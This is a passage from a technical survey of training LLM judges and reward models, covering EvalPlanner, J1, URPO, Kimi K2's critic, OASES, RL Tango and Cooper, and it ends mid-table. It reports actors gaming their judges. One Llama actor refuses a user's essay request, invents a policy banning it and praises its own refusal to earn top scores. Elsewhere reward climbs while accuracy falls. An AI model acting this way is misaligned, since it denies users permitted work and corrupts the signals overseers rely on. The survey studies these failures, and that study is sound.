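This method learns from incorrect judgments, which Self-Taught Evaluators discarded. If $k$ of the four executions of a plan in one order are correct, the four form $k(4-k)$ preference pairs, so a plan whose executions are all correct or all incorrect contributes no pairs.

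It is less clear that DPO improves the plans. By the paper's formal definition, the two chains in a pair share a plan and differ only in what follows. The shift in log-probability that DPO measures then splits into a part for the plan and a part for the rest, and the plan's part cancels:

$$\Delta_\theta(z,e^c,y^c)-\Delta_\theta(z,e^r,y^r)=\Delta_\theta(e^c,y^c\mid z)-\Delta_\theta(e^r,y^r\mid z)$$

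Here $c$ marks the chosen chain and $r$ the rejected one, and all terms also depend on the instruction and answers. These pairs teach the judge to carry out a plan but don't directly train it to prefer one plan over another. Elsewhere, Saha and colleagues describe pairs that vary in both plan and execution, which would train the plans too. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to choose between the two versions.

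### What EvalPlanner gained

Saha and colleagues trained one judge from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and another from the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| Test | Llama 3.1 | EvalPlanner from Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 | EvalPlanner from Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0% | 93.9% | 85.4% | 93.8% |
| RM-Bench | 64.9% | 80.0% | 69.5% | 82.1% |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 65.4% |
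| JudgeBench | 50.3% | 50.9% | 48.6% | 56.6% |

The RewardBench score of 93.9 is 3.9 points above the Self-Taught Evaluator's, with the largest difference in the Reasoning category (95.5 against 88.4). The mathematics pairs probably account for much of that difference. In a smaller test of two judges, each did better than the other on comparisons that resembled its training pairs. The judge trained on 2,500 MATH prompts scored 93.4 on Reasoning and 79.8 on Chat Hard, while the one trained on 2,500 WildChat prompts scored 89.3 and 82.9.

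The EvalPlanner judge trained from Llama 3.3 scored 84.3% on the hard subset of RM-Bench and 81.1% on the easy one, so polished wrong answers no longer seemed to mislead it.

JudgeBench results depended on the seed model. The judge trained from Llama 3.1 got only two more of the 350 pairs right than its seed. It gained 13 points on reasoning questions but lost about 6 on knowledge questions, where a plan to check a fact helps only if the model has learned that fact. The judge trained from Llama 3.3 got 28 more pairs right than its seed.

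Two rounds of DPO worked better than one. A single round scored 92.3 on RewardBench with 5,000 pairs and 92.5 with all 22,000. Splitting the same 22,000 pairs across two rounds scored 93.9. New chains from the improved judge evidently helped more than additional chains from the old one.

Saha and colleagues trained several judges on the 2,500 MATH prompts to see what else affected performance. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0 to 86.2. Fine-tuning on full chains, which include the reasoning, raised it to 86.8, only 0.6 points more. Adding DPO, which also trains on the failed chains, brought it to 90.5. They did not run DPO on verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the last 3.7 points depends on having reasoning to compare.

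At the fine-tuning stage, judges that could plan freely scored 86.8, compared with 84.8 for those limited to verification questions and 83.9 for those limited to a list of criteria, which did no better than the seed model. A list of criteria is suitable for judging an essay, but judging an answer to a mathematics problem requires a worked solution, which a free plan can include.

### J1: the same pairs with reinforcement learning

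With DPO, the model learns from reasoning chains it wrote before the round began. In J1, the judge writes five new judgments of each input during training, and GRPO rewards those that reach the labelled verdict. J1 prompts the judge to write criteria, a comparison and, where useful, a reference answer, but does not require a separate plan.

The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each pair of responses appears in both orders within the same training batch, which allows a stricter reward that is 1 only if the judge is right both times. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the stricter reward on an 8B model. Their headline results match those of the version that trains on both orders but rewards each verdict separately.

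The comparison uses two new tests from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs of answers to exam, mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks for which the right answer can be identified automatically. PPE Preference has about 10,200 pairs that Chatbot Arena users voted on.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
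|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7 | 56.4 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 53.0 | 55.5 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| J1 8B | 59.2 | 60.3 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.7 | 65.9 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 70.2 | 65.6 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| J1 70B | 72.9 | 66.3 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |

At 8B, EvalPlanner improved by 13.5 points on RewardBench but got slightly worse on both PPE tests and on JudgeBench. A developer who tested only on RewardBench would have missed these declines. J1, trained on the same data, improved on all six tests, so the training method seems to matter a good deal for a small model. At 70B the two are closer, and EvalPlanner is half a point ahead on RewardBench.

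That half point is notable because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which checkpoints to keep. This brings verified labels from outside the training set into a method that otherwise relies on constructed pairs, and it makes J1's RewardBench scores less informative than its others. Saha and colleagues chose EvalPlanner's checkpoints with 300 held-out constructed pairs. RM-Bench scores also need to be compared with care because, according to the two papers, EvalPlanner's evaluation counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, while J1's used one order.

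One of J1's ablations happens to give an estimate of the noise between runs. Whitehouse and colleagues tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. In standard GRPO this should change nothing, because rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The 8B judges trained with and without the negative reward scored within 0.3 points of each other on both PPE tests and RewardBench, but they differed by 2.6 points on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. Those larger gaps are mostly chance, unless the implementation departed from the standard formula or treated unreadable verdicts differently.

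By that measure, J1's lead over EvalPlanner at 70B is credible on PPE Correctness but could be luck on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval. Luck could also explain the results of an 8B judge trained with an EvalPlanner-style prompt, which scored 2.3 points higher than the default on JudgeBench and 1.6 lower on RM-Bench. With reinforcement learning, an explicit plan made no clear difference, and the default judge often wrote out criteria and reference answers anyway.

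### Scoring one answer at a time

Judges that reasoned before deciding still showed position bias. On PPE Correctness, the 70B judge changed its verdict with the order of the answers on 21.9% of pairs, and the 8B judge did so on 36.8%. The stricter reward reduced the 8B judge's rate to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.8 points.

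A pointwise judge avoids the problem because it never sees two answers together, but training one normally requires a correct score for each answer. J1 gets by with pairs. The judge reads the two answers separately, gives each a score from 0 to 10, and earns a joint reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x,y_w)>s(x,y_l)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $y_w$ is the labelled winner and $y_l$ is the loser. The judge can give any scores on the scale as long as the winner's is higher. This kind of judge could be used directly in a loop such as Meta-Rewarding.

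Whitehouse and colleagues report that the pointwise judge is more accurate than pairwise judges when a pairwise judge has to pick the right answer in both orders of presentation. On PPE Correctness, it scored 53.8% at 8B and 65.0% at 70B, compared with 43.9% and 61.2% for the best pairwise judges. However, that comparison penalises the pairwise judge whenever swapping the answers reverses its verdict, and these reversals are more common than ties between pointwise scores. If ties and reversals both get half credit, as random guessing would earn on average, both kinds of judge score about 58% at 8B and about 72% at 70B, so the pointwise judge reaches a clear verdict more often but is no better at telling which answer is right.

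Ties still limit the 70B pointwise judge, which scored only 50.6% on PPE Preference from a single judgment of each answer. Averaging 32 judgments, which breaks most ties, raised its accuracy to 65.1% there and from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness, where the pairwise judge reached 73.7% with a vote over 32 judgments. An actor trained on single pointwise scores would lose much of the available signal.

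### Correct answers and preferred answers

At 70B, J1 raised accuracy by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness but by only 0.4 on PPE Preference. The second gain may be zero, because with about 10,000 pairs, each preference score has a standard error of roughly half a point. At 8B, the gains were similar, at 4.5 points on Correctness and 3.9 on Preference.

Correctness rose on all five sets. The gain was largest on mathematics, at 12.9 points, as one would expect from a judge trained on MATH. The other four sets gained 4.7 to 6.9 points.

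No judge does very well on the preference benchmark, which partly explains the result. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 68.0%. *R-Align* reports 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.7% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Each label records one user's vote, and another user might have voted differently. Before training, the 70B Llama already scored close to the best judges, while the 8B Llama scored almost ten points lower and had room to improve.

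Noisy votes also shrink any real improvement. Suppose a judge picks the generally preferred answer with probability $a$, and each vote goes to that answer with probability $q$. The judge's measured accuracy is

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

so a gain in $a$ shows up multiplied by $2q-1$. If $q$ were 0.75, a true gain of 7.2 points would appear as 3.6. That is still far more than 0.4, so noise of this size cannot be the whole story.

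The training pairs account for some of the rest, since a judge doesn't learn from the WildChat or MATH pairs which of two sound answers people would enjoy more. Reasoning also helps more when the judge can work out the answer itself, for example by solving an equation and comparing its result with each response. No such procedure settles which of two birthday messages is warmer. In *R-Align*'s table, the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agree with the votes slightly less than the ordinary versions do.

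Another comparison in the J1 paper suggests that the constructed pairs are not the only cause. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same two Llama models on reasoning written by R1, without training them to judge. The 70B version gained 5.4 points on PPE Correctness and 0.2 on PPE Preference, and the 8B version gained 3.7 and 3.0. This is almost the same pattern as J1's. Learning to reason before answering apparently helps a small model on both tests, but helps a larger one only where answers can be checked.

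Human votes in the training data do not remove the imbalance either. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14B judge on human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena. The judge beat Llama-3.3-70B by 11.4 points on JudgeBench and by 3.9 on PPE. The paper's method of scoring PPE gives lower figures than J1's method. Before training, a panel of models debated each pair, and only pairs where the panel's verdict matched the human vote were kept, about 8,500 of 20,000. That filter may have removed many of the votes that depended on taste.

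The uneven gain suggests that judges trained this way should help a self-improvement loop most with mathematics and code, where an automatic check is often available anyway. The 70B results give little reason to expect better labels for open-ended requests, where a judge is most needed.

### Whether more accurate judges produced better actors

Neither paper trained an actor. Saha and colleagues suggested that future work use judges like theirs as reward models. In 2026, several groups trained actors against frozen reasoning judges, but most used their own judges.

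*R-Align* comes closest to testing J1's kind of reward. It trained Qwen3 judges to reach the correct verdict on existing preference data, then used each judge to train an actor that started from Qwen3-8B. A second set of judges earned a reward only if their reasoning also passed a meta-judge's check against a reference explanation, as the paper's fidelity score requires:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2 fidelity | Actor's average on eight benchmarks |
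|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 82.7 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasoning | 89.8 | 70.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 87.9 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasoning | 92.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |

The actor averaged 53.9 before training and gained 4.2 points when its own starting model, with no judge training, served as the judge. Training the 8B judge on verdicts raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but the actor trained with it scored half a point lower. At 14B, training on verdicts barely changed the judge's accuracy or the actor's score. Judges also trained on reasoning produced better actors at both sizes, but the reference explanations came from Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model.

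The same paper compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and the specialised reasoning judge RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The actor trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. RRM-32B more often reached the right verdict for a poor reason, such as preferring an answer because it had bullet points, which an actor can easily learn to add.

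Across all its judges, *R-Align* reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between a judge's accuracy and the actor's final average, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity. The low figures depend heavily on the one collapse. Recalculating from the six actors in the table, leaving out RRM-32B's, gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Six actors are too few to tell those ranges apart. Benchmark accuracy may be a fair guide among similar judges, but it did not predict the collapse.

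A reward for verdicts alone can also make a judge's reasoning worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with those human annotators gave for the same pairs of answers. After verdict-only training, a judge recovered 21% of the human reasons, down from 25% before training. Because the reward did not require the judge to compare the answers, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Whitehouse and colleagues looked at examples of J1's reasoning but did not measure whether it had changed in this way.

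To counter this, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the human reasons. The resulting judge recovered 37% of those reasons and reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% for verdict-only training. The actor also scored higher on Arena-Hard v2, an updated version of the benchmark, with 69.1% against 62.0% on creative writing and 21.2% against 19.1% on hard prompts, although the confidence intervals for hard prompts overlap. In this case better judging did accompany better answers, but the improvement came from written human explanations, which are more expensive than the rankings these methods were designed to avoid.

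*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared trained and untrained 4B judges by using each to train a 4B actor, which a separate "gold" judge then rated on an Elo scale. When the judges gave only a verdict, the actor peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one. When the judges reasoned first, the actor with the trained judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the actor with the untrained judge. Whether training the reasoning judge seemed to help therefore depended on when the actor's training stopped. In a separate experiment with checkpoints of a reasoning judge, the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the best actor.

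### Actors that learned to deceive the judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge, a stand-in for human preference that can itself be wrong. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave the score directly, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then trained with GRPO. Each judge then stayed frozen while three different actors trained against it for up to 1,200 steps.

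Agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect, did not predict what happened to the actors:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the actors |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fell as training continued |
| No reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell as training continued |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Fell as training continued |
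| Reasoning, 4B, copied reasoning then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied reasoning then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Every actor ended up with nearly perfect scores from the judge it trained against. The judge in the third row is the closest to J1, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning without copying another model. The third-row judge had almost the same agreement as the 4B judge below it, but the results were opposite.

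When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising scores, they found that the actor was exploiting the gold judge. Asked for an essay on personal habits, the Llama-3.1-8B actor refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the refusal a 9. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. Adding warnings about it to the gold judge's prompt did not help.

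The trick also worked on a benchmark not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the actor scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. Another Llama actor, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, used similar tricks to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. This makes any actor's score from an LLM judge hard to trust, including those in the studies above, unless someone also reads the answers.

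Smaller judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning probably also picked up its blind spots, so the actor could exploit weaknesses they shared with the gold judge. Judges that had not copied the reasoning had different weaknesses, which the gold judge could detect. If so, the actor exploited its judge both in the first three rows, where scores fell, and in the last two, where they rose, but the gold judge detected this only in the first three.

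More reasoning still made the judges harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on gold reasoning of three different lengths, and the finished judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. The actors exploited the judge with the shortest reasoning soonest. *RRC* (2026), which turns a judge's rankings into rewards, likewise reports that actors improve as the judge gets more computation per decision. But Liu and colleagues needed as many GPUs to run the reasoning judge as to train the actor, and pairwise judging made training about six times slower.

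At least one paper has tested J1's recipe as a source of reward, in mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used it to train a pointwise judge from Qwen3-32B on 18,774 examples with verifiable labels, in versions with and without access to a reference answer. According to the paper, the best gains in the actor (the model being trained with the judge's rewards) required a judge considerably stronger than the actor and trained on the actor's own outputs. J1 met neither condition for a self-improvement loop, since its training pairs came mostly from Mixtral and a model that judges its own answers starts with no advantage in size.

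## Training answers and judgments in one reinforcement learning run (from mid-2025)

A judge may need more training as the actor's outputs change. Meta-Rewarding trained both roles with DPO, but in rounds, with one batch of data per round. From mid-2025, researchers began training the actor and the judge in a single reinforcement learning run, which can update the judge every few steps.

Some of these systems use one set of weights for both roles, so each update to the judge also changes the actor. Others use two models, which affect each other only through rewards and training data. Nearly all of the systems, of both kinds, train the judge on labels or reference answers, so they provide more evidence about how a changing judge affects the answers than about whether judging can improve without outside information.

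### One model as player and referee

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, called the two roles "player" and "referee". Their main experiment starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, and turns three kinds of data into GRPO tasks:

| Data | What the model writes | Reward | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding problems | A solution | Whether it passes an automatic check | Known answers |
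| Several ranked answers to one prompt | A score for each answer | Agreement with the known ranking | Human or AI preferences |
| Open-ended prompts | Eight answers | The model's own score for each answer | The model itself |

The reward for ranked answers is Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

$$R=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

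Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is the answer's place in the known ranking, with higher numbers for better answers. A pair adds 1 to the sum if the model orders it correctly, subtracts 1 if the model reverses it, and adds 0 if the scores tie. Four answers make six pairs, so a judgment that reverses one of them and gets the rest right earns (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

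For an open-ended prompt, the model scores all eight of its answers in a single prompt, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. This trains the model to answer but not to judge, because nothing checks whether the scores were right. It learns to judge only from the preference datasets. So that the model has some practice judging first, Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps.

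As in Meta-Rewarding, uniformly generous scores do no harm unless some of them reach the top of the scale.

### What URPO gained

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with ordinary GRPO, using a frozen judge that they had trained on the same preference data. They also varied the mix of data. GPT-4o was the judge for AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics figure is an average over six benchmarks:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics | RewardBench |
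|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| GRPO with a frozen generative judge | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 (the judge) |
| URPO, equal parts of all three | 44.84 | 35.66 | Not reported |
| URPO without open-ended prompts | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| URPO without checkable problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO without preference data | Not reported | Not reported | 62.39 |

The paper's abstract presents 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench as results of one unified model, but they come from models trained on different mixes. The model that scored 85.15 as a judge scored only 31.43 as an actor, ten points below the untrained base model. Learning to judge answers and solve mathematics problems evidently did not improve its open-ended answers.

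Preference data improved judging the most. Without it, the RewardBench score was only about five points above the base model's, and Lu and colleagues concluded that a base model's own rewards are not enough to produce a reliable judge. They did not report an AlpacaEval score for this mix, although it would have shown how much a poor judge harms the answers.

Checkable problems mattered less for judging. A judge trained on both preferences and checkable problems scored 1.6 points higher than one trained on preferences alone. Removing the checkable problems from the full mix lowered the mathematics score by 7 points but the AlpacaEval score by only 1.7, about one standard error for 805 prompts.

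URPO's 2.6-point lead over the frozen judge on AlpacaEval could also be chance. But it led by 2.5 to 5.3 points when training started from three other models, so the advantage is probably real. In mathematics, its leads with those three models were small or absent (0.2, −0.2 and 1.0 points). One of the three was a version of Llama 3.1 with extra reasoning training, which Lu and colleagues used because training collapsed on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

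These results don't isolate the effect of a judge that keeps learning, because URPO's actor also trained on the preference data, while the actor with the frozen judge did not. A run that froze URPO's judge after the first 100 steps would have separated the two effects.

### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI used a related method at much larger scale for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters that it released in July 2025. K2 ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts, and Moonshot calls it the "critic" in this role. Its training has three parts:

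1. Fine-tuning on open-source and in-house preference data gives the critic its initial ability.
2. During reinforcement learning, K2 also works on problems with checkable answers. Its latest attempts, together with the results of the checks, continuously update the critic.
3. The critic compares K2's answers to open-ended prompts in pairs, using several sets of rubrics. Some describe the general qualities of a good assistant, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

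Unlike URPO's judge, the critic learns from the current actor's outputs, but only on checkable tasks. Moonshot expects a critic that gets better at recognising correct solutions to also become a better judge of helpfulness or creative writing. The results for J1 give this limited support, since training the 70B judge helped far more with checkable answers than with users' preferences.

Moonshot published no ablation of the critic's updates, so how much those updates contributed to K2's answers is unknown. Moonshot describes K2 as judging its own outputs but also refers to the critic as a model with its own updates, so it is unclear whether the actor and critic share one set of weights throughout.

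### Judging an unfinished search

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. A reward for the final answer alone does not reveal which searches helped. After each search, therefore, the same model also answers the original question from what it has found so far. The method compares this interim answer with the known one, using F1, a measure of word overlap. If $\gamma_t$ is the score after search $t$, that search earns

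$$r_t=\alpha\,(\gamma_t-\gamma_{t-1})$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ by default. Each interim answer also earns $\gamma_t$ as a reward of its own, which trains the model to evaluate its searches. This is an unusual kind of judging, because the model never writes a verdict. It tests the evidence by trying to use it, and the known answer determines the score.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the birthday of the director of *The Opposite of Sex*, which is April 14, 1955. Before searching, it guesses "April 20, 1962", which has one of three words right and scores 0.333. The first search identifies the director as Don Roos, and the interim answer becomes "April 14, 1950", which scores 0.667. The model finds the date with a second search, and the score rises to 1. The reward for each search is about 0.17.

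The rewards across all $T$ searches add up to $\alpha(\gamma_T-\gamma_0)$, so the actor cannot increase the total by splitting its work into extra steps. The example also shows a weakness, because the model's score rose while it was still partly guessing. The first search had found nothing about a birth date.

An evaluator trained on another model's searches may fail because each search state contains the current actor's own queries, results and reasoning. As the actor learns, these become less like the evaluator's training data, so the evaluator may miss evidence that the actor has found and reward the wrong searches.

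Using the current actor without training it to evaluate does not solve the problem. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained only to search had to identify the first use of the East Sitting Hall in the White House. It found the right passage and correctly answered "reception room", but its interim answers were "Congress held its first full session", "1792" and "2,161,000", the last copied from an example in its prompt. All three scored 0, so neither of its useful searches would have earned a reward.

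They also tried several other evaluators, including much larger ones. The table gives the actor's F1 on two sets of questions that require facts from more than one document:

| How the actor learned | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained to search and evaluate | 60.62 | 30.73 |
| Current actor as an untrained evaluator | 57.16 | 27.46 |
| Frozen Qwen 7B as evaluator | 57.65 | 27.88 |
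| Frozen Qwen 32B as evaluator | 57.11 | 28.05 |
| Frozen GPT-4o as evaluator | 57.38 | 28.24 |
| Trained to search and evaluate, but no rewards for single searches | 58.80 | 27.62 |
| Trained only to search, with no rewards for single searches | 58.42 | 28.79 |

As an evaluator, GPT-4o was hardly better than the 7B model. On both sets, the actor did slightly worse with any evaluator that did not learn alongside it than with no evaluator. The mismatch between actor and evaluator would explain this, but GPT-4o's result may have another cause. GPT-4o can probably answer many of these questions from memory, which makes $\gamma_0$ high and leaves little improvement to reward.

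Results on a third set, 2WikiMultihopQA, are harder to interpret because the paper reports two different scores for the full method. The ablation lists 59.69, which is higher than the score with any frozen evaluator, but the main results list 58.14, which is lower than the scores with three of them.

### Two models that learn in turn

*RL Tango* (2025) keeps the roles in separate models. The actor is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the verifier is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. The verifier marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution.

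The actor earns 1 for a correct final answer. Each of the solution's $K$ steps also earns $1/K$ or $-1/K$, depending on the verifier's mark. The method works out a separate advantage for each kind of reward and combines them:

$$\hat A=(1-\alpha)\,\hat A_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\hat A_{\text{step}}$$

With GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001, so the verifier has the most influence early in training and the actor has little chance to exploit it later. The verifier receives a reward of 1 if its overall verdict matches the known correctness of the answer, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps of the answer. After the verifier warms up for 40 training steps, training alternates between three actor updates and one verifier update.

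At first, the verifier learned to reject every solution, because the actor's early solutions were mostly wrong and always answering "incorrect" earned a high reward. The remedy was to weight each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or incorrect. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, and the correct ones make up a quarter of the total weight instead of a tenth.

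Tango raised the actor's average score on five mathematics benchmarks to 46.1%, from 37.0% with GRPO that rewarded only final answers. Some of these benchmarks are very small, and the increase from 10% to 20% on AIME 2025 represents three more problems solved out of 30. The gains on MATH-500 (74.6% to 81.4%) and OlympiadBench (36.9% to 43.9%) are more dependable. Improvements were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

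The verifier also improved. It reached an F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in the steps of a solution, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It learned to locate errors even though its training labels covered only whole solutions.

The paper's ablation froze each model in turn to test whether both had to learn. It used 1.5B models on a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With the actor frozen, the verifier improved for a while and then levelled off. With the verifier frozen, the actor made no progress for 20 steps and finished below an actor trained without any verifier.

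### A reward model that changes with the actor

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, also used two models, but their judge is a conventional reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the question, a reference answer and the actor's solution, then outputs a number between 0 and 1. In each training step, the actor learns from these scores through GRPO, and the reward model learns from new pairs:

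1. An automatic checker, Math-Verify, identifies solutions from the current actor that match the reference answer. The method picks one of them at random as the better solution.
2. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the checker does not reject the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
3. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewrite. If the method cannot make a valid pair for a problem, it skips that problem.

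The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(R(q,a,o_{\text{pos}})-R(q,a,o_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's raw score, $q$ is the question, $a$ is the reference answer, and $o_{\text{pos}}$ and $o_{\text{neg}}$ are the original and the rewrite.

Hong and colleagues did not want to rely on the checker for all the rewards because it often fails to recognise answers in unfamiliar formats. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 correct ones. Its approvals are much more reliable than its rejections. The second step depends on a rejection, though a solution the assistant has deliberately altered is more likely to be wrong than an ordinary rejected one.

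The table gives the actor's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. For Qwen with the frozen reward model, the paper reports a higher average of 38.9%.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Automatic checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated with the actor | 58.0% | 42.7% |

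With the frozen reward model, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while accuracy on MATH-500 fell, which is a clear case of reward hacking. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. But the updated model beat the automatic checker by only half a point, so a learned reward model may not be worth adding where a checker exists.

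The updates did not make the reward model noticeably more accurate. Its score on VerifyBench, a fixed benchmark for checking answers against references, stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout training. Perhaps the updates prevented the collapse by shifting the reward model's weaknesses before the actor could learn to exploit them. The pairs do not target those weaknesses directly, since a wrong solution that fools the reward model is never used as the worse member of a pair. Hong and colleagues did not test whether continued training on old pairs would have worked as well.

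### How much the judge needs fresh data

Other systems also train the judge on the current actor's work. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and to score its own solutions in pairs, using tests to establish which are correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to verify answers from the latest solving phase. It also tries training on verification before any training on answers.

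The ablations consistently show that freezing the judge can do serious harm. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports the largest loss apart from Cooper's. With a frozen verifier, the actor solved 9.8% of AIME 2025 problems in one attempt instead of 18.2%, and 28.8% in at least one of 16 attempts instead of 47.0%. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the actor diverged from it.

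But a judge that keeps learning gets more training as well as fresher data, and most of these experiments do not separate the two effects. Tango's frozen verifier had hardly learned its task, so its failure is weak evidence about freezing a good one. Cooper's reward model was already accurate when Hong and colleagues froze it, so that collapse is better evidence that a frozen judge can become inadequate as the actor keeps training.

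Tango's run with a frozen actor comes closest to isolating the effect of the training data. The verifier kept training, but only on solutions from an unchanging actor, and it stopped improving sooner than the verifier whose actor was also learning. The paper measured the two verifiers' accuracy on different solutions, though, which may explain some of the gap. None of these papers includes a cleaner test, which would give two judges equal amounts of training, one on old outputs and one on new, and then train an actor with each.

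### Whether the two roles help each other

The usual argument for shared weights is that answering and judging draw on the same abilities. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* for a model that writes research reports and learns which criteria to judge them by. Both tasks require understanding the request, weighing evidence and following a long argument, so training on one should strengthen features that the other uses. They also note that models that write better reports tend to evaluate them better. This correlation is weak support, because a stronger model is usually better at both tasks whether or not training on one helps the other.

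The OASES ablation tests this more directly. One version trained the model to evaluate its searches but gave no rewards based on those evaluations, so evaluation training could help the actor only through the shared weights. Compared with training on search alone, its F1 was 0.4 points higher on HotpotQA and 1.2 points lower on MuSiQue. The benefit appeared only when the evaluations also supplied rewards. In URPO, training on solving problems improved judging only slightly, and training on judgments and checkable problems together did not improve open-ended answers.

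Neither URPO nor OASES compares its single model with two separate models trained together on the same data, so neither shows whether sharing weights improves the results or mainly saves memory. Tango's gains suggest that sharing is not necessary, at least in mathematics.

### When the two rewards conflict

Training both roles at once can also make the answers worse. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) found this when a model was trained on the sum of two rewards, one for its answer and one for the accuracy of the verification score it wrote in the same output.

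A simplified example with rewards of 0 or 1 shows why. Suppose a group contains these four outputs:

| Answer | Model's own assessment | Total reward | Advantage from the total | Advantage for the answer alone | Advantage for the assessment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Correct" | 2 | +1.4 | +1 | +1 |
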